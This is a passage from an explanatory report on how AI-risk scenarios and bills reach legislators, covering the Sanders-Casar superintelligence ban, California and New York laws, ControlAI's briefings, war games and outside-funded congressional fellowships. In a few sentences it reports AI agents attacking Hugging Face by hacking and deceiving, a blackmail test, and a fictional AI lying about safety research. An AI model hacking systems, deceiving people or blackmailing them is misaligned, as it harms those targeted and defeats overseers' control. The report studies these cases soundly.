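Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, the same capacity that speeds up the race in *AI 2027*. Casar told reporters that the others include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's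 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The list also includes hacking into computers. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any one of these traits, even if a company used it only internally.

Current models fail this test easily. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face displayed at least two of the traits, hacking and deception. A model that bluffs at poker also deceives humans, unless a court defines deception more narrowly. Reason cites a METR estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI use in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the rate of improvement counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

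Reason objects that the bill would therefore criminalise existing AI for what later AI might do. The best evidence that it would cover existing AI comes from the sponsors' own September press release, which said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

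The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. The summary includes any AI that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. "Broad" is an easier standard to meet than Hawley and Blumenthal's "most", and the sponsors did not add Hawley and Blumenthal's other conditions. A model that writes software, translates languages and passes professional examinations arguably meets the definition already.

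Casar had partly answered the objection when the sponsors unveiled the bill. He said it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Under the summary, a new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to fix a model instead of destroying it. Sanders defended the pause more directly, telling reporters that it is "irresponsible" to let industry leaders make their products more advanced if they acknowledge that they are losing control.

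Sanders's argument is stronger than Casar's. If Sanders is right about the danger, a law that leaves the most advanced models untouched would be pointless, and he can accept that the bill would hit companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Casar's reassurance is harder to reconcile with the bill's text. An AI that speeds up medical research by writing code and analysing experiments can probably do the same for AI research, and nobody has a reliable way to remove one ability while keeping the other. The bill would also put researchers at risk of prison for merely possessing a capable model, which the sponsors could have avoided by limiting the criminal penalties to large developers.

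People who share some of the sponsors' worries also objected. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and would consider a temporary pause lasting years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) rejected the idea altogether. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and cost savings for families.

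Britain also had a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). A British ban would not meet Marcus's objection unless China joined in. The American sponsors tried to address this by making international agreements against superintelligence a goal of US policy, but their domestic pause would not depend on one.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

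California and New York have both passed laws about catastrophic AI. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's legislators set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion when they passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

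Such numbers make some arguments easier to settle. The Hugging Face attack was alarming, but it killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it wasn't a catastrophe under either standard. A court could reach that conclusion without deciding what the agents' goals were. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, however, a court would have to decide which of an AI's traits could lead to superintelligence.

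The record doesn't strongly support the idea that legislators will pass a law about measurable harm but not one about a storyline. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also had a threshold, covering mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Lieu and Moran included numbers in their kill-switch bill, and Congress has not passed it. SB 53 also contains storylines. Its threshold applies only if the AI contributes to the harm in particular ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

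The duties probably matter more than the definitions. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue them for failing to prevent catastrophic harm. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Companies could accept these duties more easily, and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. Two laws and one veto are too few to settle the question. Democrats also controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both states, but they did not have the same control in Washington.

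A threshold also specifies only how much harm an accident must cause, not how likely the accident is. A developer in California still has to judge in advance whether its model creates a "foreseeable and material" risk of an accident that kills more than 50 people.

The FRONTIER Act, another bill before the U.S. Congress (2026), addresses risk directly. A provision of the July 2026 text compares a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2%. Schumer's experts had given estimates of p(doom) from zero to double digits, so the result would depend heavily on whom the government asked. Including probability in the rule is more honest than pretending that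 nobody needs it, but it would bring the dispute over p(doom) into the administration of the law.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Gizmodo describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would restrict state regulation of AI, though its supporters say it would hold the most powerful systems accountable at the federal level.

### Which bills were meant to pass?

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

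| Bill or law | Event named | Main rule | Enforcer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch Act (2023) | AI launches a nuclear weapon or picks its targets | No federal money for it | None named | Expired in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Loss of control, scheming and other incidents | Join a testing program | Energy Department | Not passed; sent to Senate Commerce Committee |
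| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Ten deaths, $100 million in damage, concealment or loss of control | Keep a kill switch, report incidents | Homeland Security | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Superintelligence or one precursor trait | Do not build, own, fund or use it | New AI department | Not passed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish safety plans, report incidents | State attorney general | In force |
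| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar large-scale harm | Publish safety plans, report incidents | State attorney general | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

A messaging bill is one its sponsors introduce mainly to state a position. Useful clues are whether they sought support from the other party, whether they had a realistic route to a vote, and whether they wrote the text as if someone would have to administer it. Failure alone isn't enough to identify a messaging bill, because most bills in Congress fail.

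By these standards, the kill-switch bill was a serious attempt. It had a sponsor from each party, rules for appeals, and an exemption for small violations that companies fix within 30 days. Lieu said in August that he wanted it "across the finish line this year". Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also had support from both parties. Its sponsors were still asking for a vote in September 2026, a year after the U.S. Senate sent it to committee. The Senate had taken no further recorded action by that summer. The nuclear bill had a Republican sponsor in the House and might have passed as part of the defence act. It was partly symbolic because it repeated existing policy, but Markey tried to get it passed.

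The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act looks much more like a messaging bill. The sponsors announced it before they had released the full text, and in their first press release they described the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines beyond human control (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They released the text on 23 September, six weeks before the elections, when Republicans controlled both chambers. The day before, Trump had told the UN that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Candidates can support the ban in 2028 even if Congress hasn't voted on it, and Wu reported that progressives saw it as a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress.

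Sanders's data center moratorium of March 2026 is another likely messaging bill. He introduced it alone (U.S. Congress, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). In an earlier draft (U.S. Congress, 2026), he quoted both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, including the latter's conditions about scientific consensus and public support. The signatories had asked for limits on training powerful AI or building superintelligence, but Sanders used their words to support a halt to all data center construction, including centers that would only run existing models.

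A messaging bill can still help produce a law, because it gives others a proposal to narrow. Sanders has kept making the broad case. In February 2026 he told the Senate that the world was at the beginning of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). In another Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported.

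In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The larger bill mentions the term once and never defines it, according to Reason. A skinny bill would have to specify how much of the work on its successor an AI may do, and who may enter a company's laboratory to check.

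## How does a scenario get from its authors to an official?

Legislators who write bills about self-improving AI have little time to look for scenarios themselves. Often a broker, such as a campaign group, a think tank or a colleague, chooses one, shortens it and brings it to them.

### The usual route

In a typical case, the scenario changes a little at each step.

1. The authors publish. *AI 2027* has a date for every step and two endings.
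2. A broker cuts the scenario to a page and adds a request. The alternative endings are likely to go first, because the page has to lead to one recommendation.
3. A staffer reads the page or meets the broker, and remembers what would be easy to explain to a busy boss.
4. The staffer drafts a question or a few lines of a speech. There is hardly room for a probability, let alone the conditions attached to it.
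5. The member decides whether to use the draft, and may alter it while speaking. McGuire moved Hammond's forecast forward by three years in this way.

Nobody appears to have published the emails and drafts behind a single citation, so this account of the route combines different cases. A caveat can disappear along the way without anyone being dishonest. If the broker, the staffer and the member each keep a given caveat 70% of the time, it reaches the audience about a third of the time (0.7^3 = 34%).

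Some officials skip most of these steps. Dunn read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter, and Vance said he had read *AI 2027* himself.

### *AI 2027* on one page

On 3 April 2025, the Center for AI Policy published *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, a one-page summary of *AI 2027*. The summary keeps the story's main mechanism, in which AI agents begin by bungling simple tasks, become useful for AI research, match the best human researchers and then overtake them. By late 2027 in the story, governments and companies must decide whether to pause, push ahead or attack their rivals.

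The summary stops there and leaves out both endings, so a reader would not learn that slowing down also leads to trouble, by giving a small committee power over everyone else. The subtitle, "A Logical Progression to Crisis", makes the sequence sound more certain than its writers thought it was. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "the real future will probably be quite different in many ways".

The Center for AI Policy asked how likely the scenario was and answered that the writers acknowledged their uncertainty, "but look at the news". It pointed to recent progress in AI agents and a call for Google employees to work faster. Those are reasons to think AI is improving quickly, but a staffer can't tell from them whether the chance of this particular crisis is 2% or 50%.

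The group ended by asking for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. It had already recommended these audits to the Trump administration, so it was using the scenario to support an existing proposal. It also argued that the government should act whether superintelligence was one year away or ten, which would mean the case for audits didn't depend on the scenario's dates. An audit might well catch an AI that lies about safety research, as one does in *AI 2027*, but it would not settle whether a company that had caught its AI lying should carry on because China was close behind.

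### When the authors bring their own policy

Vance is the AI Futures Project's best-documented reader in government, though he gave no sign of having adopted the writers' views on slowing down.

The AI Futures Project also acts as a broker. On its website, it offers to run its tabletop exercise on request and directs readers to fellowships that can lead to work in government.

*AI 2040* proposes its own policy, which leaves brokers less room to attach a different one. It calls for AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios, so that outsiders can check their work. It also calls for more companies and countries to share power over AI. Even in its slow future, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

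When the AI Futures Project launched *AI 2040*, it warned that summaries "don't really do it justice", because the point was to work things out step by step. Semafor then summarised the plan as a "temporary pause of frontier AI research". But in *AI 2040*, companies keep building more capable systems, only slowly and in the open. A legislator who would reject a pause might accept that. Semafor also called *AI 2027* a prediction that humanity "doesn't make it" if AI progress continues unchecked. This fairly describes one of the scenario's two endings, including the condition, but omits the other.

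Kokotajlo had modest hopes for the new plan. He told Axios that it was good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

### How committees choose witnesses

A broker who becomes a witness can put a scenario on the record without relying on a staffer's summary. Committee members and their staff look for possible witnesses for the chair to approve. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. About 25% were government officials, 9% came from companies, and 8% came from think tanks and universities combined.

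House committees invited proportionally more officials, researchers and companies to hearings that were not about a specific bill, and more trade unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings that were. Ban and colleagues conclude that committees first try to learn about a subject and later want to know who will support or oppose a law. A forecaster therefore has a better chance of testifying before anyone has drafted a bill. The June 2025 hearing at which Beall raised superintelligence was not about a specific bill.

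Who testifies also depends on which party controls the House. When the president's opponents ran it, the share of government officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, an increase of about a fifth. Officials' share fell mainly in hearings on subjects the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses. Democrats won the House in November 2026 and will run it under a Republican president from January 2027. If the old pattern holds, think tanks will get more seats at AI hearings, but only about two more in every hundred.

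Congress once had its own experts on new technology, in the Office of Technology Assessment. Republican leaders abolished it in 1995, and Ban and colleagues estimate that the committees that had relied on it most then invited at least 24% fewer outside researchers. They think the office's staff had helped committees find experts and judge between them. The comparison depends on only two heavily affected committees, and Congress cut committee staff in the same year, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the finding fits the idea that a committee needs some expertise of its own to choose experts well, and that without it the committee depends more on whoever suggests witnesses.

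Ban and colleagues also counted words associated with analysis, and found that officials and researchers used the most. The count measures how analytical testimony sounds, so a detailed forecast full of technical terms would score well even if every date in it were wrong. The data end in 2018 and cover only public testimony, whereas much of the work on AI scenarios happens in private meetings.

### ControlAI's briefings

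Leticia García Martínez leads work with British parliamentarians at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI published her unusually detailed account of meetings with lawmakers, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). She reports that MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. She estimates that 80 to 85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots.

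In Britain, the broker often talks directly to the politician. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a later post by García Martínez, counts 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staffers attended the other 14.

García Martínez advises against opening with a scenario. If she says that AI could cause extinction, the listener asks how, and a story about an AI escaping its developers can seem abrupt to someone who knows little about AI. Instead, she first shows politicians the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explains what worries the signatories. This is a good way to get a hearing, but politicians accept the warning partly because of who signed it, before they learn how the disaster might happen.

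She uses officials in the same way. To support the warning about loss of control, she quotes a 2025 speech by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Kyle had cited a report led by Bengio, who also signed the extinction statement. An MP who hears from Kyle, Bengio and a worried colleague may think that all three reached the same view independently, when Kyle and the colleague were partly relying on Bengio.

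García Martínez also looks for lines that politicians can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A politician who supports the campaign will have to explain why, and may forget a technical argument that seemed persuasive in the meeting. She also brings newspaper articles, which politicians often ask to keep. These methods help a warning get through the later steps, but they favour memorable arguments over more complete ones.

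At the end, ControlAI asks the politician to sign a statement. Its first sentence repeats the 2023 statement's call to make extinction risk from AI a global priority, but omits the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. The rest says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Neither point was in the 2023 statement. ControlAI has since argued to parliamentarians for a prohibition on superintelligence, but signing this statement does not commit anyone to a ban.

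### What ControlAI has achieved

Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers backed the campaign, although staffers and MPs had told García Martínez early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, according to García Martínez. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and politicians found it easier to join people they trusted. ControlAI then opened its meetings in Canada, Germany and the United States by saying that dozens of British lawmakers recognised the danger. A Canadian MP learns from this that the worry is respectable, but gets almost no new evidence about AI, since the British lawmakers had mostly heard the same briefing.

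About a third of the lawmakers in the first 70 or so briefings signed. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a later assessment by volunteers, puts the figure at 48.5%. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, or its supporters may have introduced it to colleagues who already agreed with them. Both figures come from ControlAI's own records and cover only people who accepted a meeting.

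The volunteers disclose that they work with ControlAI and that some of its staff belong to their group and could comment on the draft. They rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British history, with 125 signatures in 16 months and only about three staff working on the British Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took more than five years to get 246. But 32 of the 125 signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the rest are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so fewer than 50 are MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the EU, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it had well-connected leaders and a cause that many MPs already supported.

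ControlAI's claims about what followed are harder to check. It says its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Two of its people testified, as did Malo Bourgon, who had been at Schumer's forum. ControlAI was clearly involved, but only ControlAI says that it caused the hearings. It also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In the debate on a moratorium, however, Lord Hunt relied on Amodei and the AI Security Institute.

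The best evidence of influence is an amendment that the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help in March 2026. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, including one where severe harm was reasonably likely but had not happened. Lieu and Moran's American bill would apply only after an incident. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

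From official disclosures, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department alone, Google had 37 meetings, while all the non-industry groups together had 28. The comparison with ControlAI is somewhat unfair, because it concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers. But it suggests that ministers, who have the most power to act on a scenario, heard far more from companies that sell AI than from ControlAI.

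### Sanders brings the experts in

A politician can also act as the broker. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 9 September that Sanders had written to fellow senators about Coxon's resignation the day before. He wrote that "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue" and invited them to a private briefing the following week with Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

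Sanders's private Senate briefing was allotted one hour, from four to five o'clock on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reports that nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak. Schumer, by contrast, had brought company executives and their critics together, so senators could hear them disagree. But Cotra could give a first-hand account of what real AI agents had done, which most of Schumer's forum on doomsday lacked.

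Axios reported that Sanders had already announced his ban on superintelligence on 3 September, so the briefing didn't give him the idea. He also had a good sense of what his guests would say, because at a panel he held that April, Tegmark and three other speakers had agreed that Hinton's p(doom) of 10 to 20% was not overstated (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*). He brought in experts who could persuade his colleagues that the danger was real.

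It is unclear whether the briefing changed any senator's position. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). But he was one of the speakers, and Coxon's resignation had already set off dozens of statements in Congress before the briefing began. Better evidence would be a senator who took a new position and credited the briefing.

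### Officials act out the future

In a tabletop exercise, officials receive news of an imagined crisis and decide what to do. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior American officials who advise the president. Organisers present a development in frontier AI that threatens national or economic security, and the participants must recommend a response.

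RAND's European branch has worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, to run similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 to 20 senior officials at each session playing members of a cabinet. In July 2026, members and staff of two US House committees played a war game in which they dealt with AI-backed cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

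Officials who play through a scenario in an exercise have to choose between alternatives, so they can see that the outcome depends on what people do. They also find out which facts they would need before deciding. A one-page summary usually loses both of these points. But players get little sense of how likely the crisis is. If the designers think it has a 5% chance of happening, every group still plays through it, because without a crisis there would be little to do. Officials may come away thinking that the crisis is more likely than the designers believe.

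*Intelligence Rising*, a card-and-dice game about the race to build advanced AI, has the longest record. Academics have been developing it since 2019. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They report that races between AI developers were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says the project "validates growing alarm" about competition. That overstates the evidence, because the designers decided what the players could do and what would happen if they neglected safety. The games can show how people behave under those rules, which may themselves be wrong.

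Gruetzemacher and colleagues also point to areas where they believe the game taught players about the uncertainties of governing AI. They are well placed to notice a lively discussion, but they designed or ran the game, and players who seem impressed at the time may not act differently afterwards. The Center for AI Policy's exercise for emergency services has the same problem. The Center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the discussions "should be a wake-up call for government officials" (Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*), but he was expressing a hope rather than reporting a measured result.

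A fair test would not be very difficult. Organisers could invite 60 officials and randomly assign half to play in the spring and half in the autumn. In the summer, all 60 would answer the same questions about how likely the crisis is and what their departments have done to prepare for it. To find out whether the game itself makes the difference, the organisers could give the autumn group the same scenario to read in the spring.

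## Do funded fellowships and think tanks tilt which futures officials hear?

Some brokers work inside the offices they advise. A non-profit may pay a fellow to spend a year in the Senate, helping to write bills and questions that an outside campaigner can only suggest. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon alleged in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a network of fellows and think tanks was pushing Congress to focus on distant AI disasters. He established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it is much less clear whether they changed what members of Congress heard or believed.

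### How a placed fellowship works

Few people in Congress work only on AI. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...*, found that apparently no House member directly employed such a person. In most offices, a staffer covers AI along with other subjects. Committee staff write technical briefings, which members' own staff then adapt. A fellow with time to specialise can therefore matter a good deal. Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill, was recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff in October 2026.

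The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit founded in 2022, places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes how the 2027 fellowship works. Applicants answer written questions, give references, do interviews and complete a short paid work test, but they don't need policy experience. Successful applicants train part time from January to March, mostly online, and learn how the federal government works and how to write memos.

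Horizon fellows spend April and May looking for a host. Horizon introduces them to offices and prepares them for interviews, but the fellows decide where to apply, and most receive several offers. The host supervises and directs their work while Horizon pays for it. A fellow will earn $130,000 a year plus $17,000 for benefits, and a senior fellow at least $190,000. Placements last up to two years, and Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

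The scheme is competitive but small. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had well over 1,000 applications for one recent round, according to its job advertisement *Program Director (Talent)*. It has just over 100 fellows and alumni, many of whom never worked in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by November 2025, in a Congress with 535 voting members.

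According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Under House ethics guidance, members should not give outside-funded fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. That rule is easier to apply to a company that wants a contract than to a philanthropist who wants stricter AI laws and says they would benefit everyone.

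### Who pays for Horizon

The fellowship began in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that AI could end human life. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first year's fellows, some of their hosts and the running of the programme. Of the 15 people it listed in that cohort, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Horizon then took over the fellowship. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving because it was working with more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

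Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this in 2023. Another $17.4 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money from donors not named in the filings. In 2024, two of these intermediaries provided $10.9 million of the $11.5 million recorded.

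An outsider therefore can't tell whether Moskovitz's share has fallen or who has replaced him. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, did not answer when Politico asked how much of the budget still came from Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that Horizon turns away donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. This is a good rule, but the public can't check whether Horizon follows it when most of the money comes from unnamed people.

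### The accusation and the replies

Politico reported that Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators who ran the AI forums with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had one who came directly from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows were working for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the Pentagon, and the departments of State and Homeland Security.

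One accusation from Bordelon's sources was that the network would draw attention away from harms AI was already doing, such as bias and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would look at AI once and then move on. The other accusation concerned the network's ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that requiring licences for advanced AI would protect the few companies that could afford to comply.

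These accusations need different evidence, because a donor who sincerely fears extinction could distort a debate without earning anything, while a donor with shares in an AI company could profit from a sensible law. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted to bar fellows from working on any subject in which their funder had policy interests. His rule would cover both cases but would also keep many specialists from working on the only subject they know well.

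Zwetsloot replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not select for belief in long-term AI risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, called the idea that money motivated it "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the largest models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups. That is true of start-ups that stay small, but one trying to catch up with Anthropic would also need a licence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had in any case opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

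The offices' answers varied.

- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on his licensing plan, but said that the senator made his own decisions.
- Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow.
- Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.
- The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked on the committee's own priorities, including American competitiveness.
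- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its former fellow, by then a permanent employee, had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act.
- Rounds's office did not reply.

### What Politico showed and what it inferred

Politico documented the funding and the placements, and used photographs to show that at least two fellows attended Schumer's first forum. It also reported that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles" in writing AI bills, based partly on a job description for Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. The description said that congressional fellows would draft legislation, educate members and prepare for hearings, which many congressional staff also do. Politico did not present a draft bill, briefing or question written by a fellow, or show that any senator had changed position after a fellow arrived.

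The May 2024 roadmap gives some reason to doubt that the fellows had much power to push catastrophe up the agenda. Three of the four senators who wrote it had Horizon fellows in 2023, but it barely mentions doomsday. The senators might have written even less about catastrophe without the fellows, and Young's fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. But if the network had really "taken over Washington", its influence should be easier to see in a document its hosts helped write.

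Blumenthal's licensing plan has an obvious alternative origin too, since Altman had proposed licences in front of him at the May 2023 hearing.

The story grew when others repeated it. Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of its first fellows on its own website, yet Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that it was "covertly wielding influence". The chain of payments was still easy to miss, because a voter who reads a bill has no reason to search a charity's website for the person who may have drafted it. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, was right to ask for full disclosure.

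The Washington Examiner made a similar inference about computer chips two years later. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. According to Horizon's profiles, two other fellows worked on export controls, one of them "supporting" the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. But a senator who wants to beat China has reason enough to favour American buyers, regardless of his views on human extinction. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments.

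### Did the organisers choose believers?

At first, the fellowship's organisers looked for people who shared the funder's concerns. Open Philanthropy's 2021 launch post listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first among the qualities it sought besides seniority. Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future should be a leading moral priority. The application asked how the applicant's plans "align with Open Philanthropy's goals", according to TPF, the account the organisers used to answer questions online. An August 2022 document found by Politico also mentioned candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that the programme valued ideological diversity.

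This is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that nobody considered applicants' beliefs. Horizon's denial may well be accurate for the later programme, whose published criteria for 2027 stress expertise and don't mention catastrophe. Applicants can also be interested in a risk without thinking it is large. One member of the first cohort worked on fairness in public technology, and another had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives. That group later helped hold a congressional briefing on AI and civil rights as a counterweight to the Open Philanthropy network.

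Even without screening, the fellows would probably be more worried about AI than the average engineer. People who think a technology could be dangerous have more reason to leave a well-paid job and spend a year writing memos about it. Similarly, people who worry about an invasion have more reason to join the army, and a legislator can still learn a lot from them.

### Older fellowships and company money

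Outside groups were paying for congressional staff long before people in Washington talked about the probability of an AI catastrophe. IEEE-USA's *General Information* describes a program for engineers with a $95,000 stipend, and the American Physical Society's *Congressional Science Fellowship* lists a stipend of $88,992 for physicists. Physics fellows interview with offices and choose one, much as Horizon's do. The society invites its fellows to join its policy committee after their year in Congress, so a continuing tie to the sponsor is not unusual.

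Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, and to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has run science fellowships for decades. TPF had said that the new scheme's training and placements would closely resemble theirs, but that selection would differ because it was "particularly excited" by people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies. The comparison is less independent than it was, because Horizon has given TechCongress $240,000 and the AAAS $150,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

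In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others also helped pay for AI fellows whom the AAAS placed in Senate offices. Stretton's objection applies to these fellows more directly than to Horizon's, because the companies would have to obey any law the senators passed. Google's charity and Microsoft also support a centre that teaches public servants to "better understand, use and deploy AI", and Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review* counts more than 300 state and local officials trained that year. Officials who attend will mostly hear a scenario in which AI makes government work better, though nobody has written an exposé about it.

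### Think tanks on several sides

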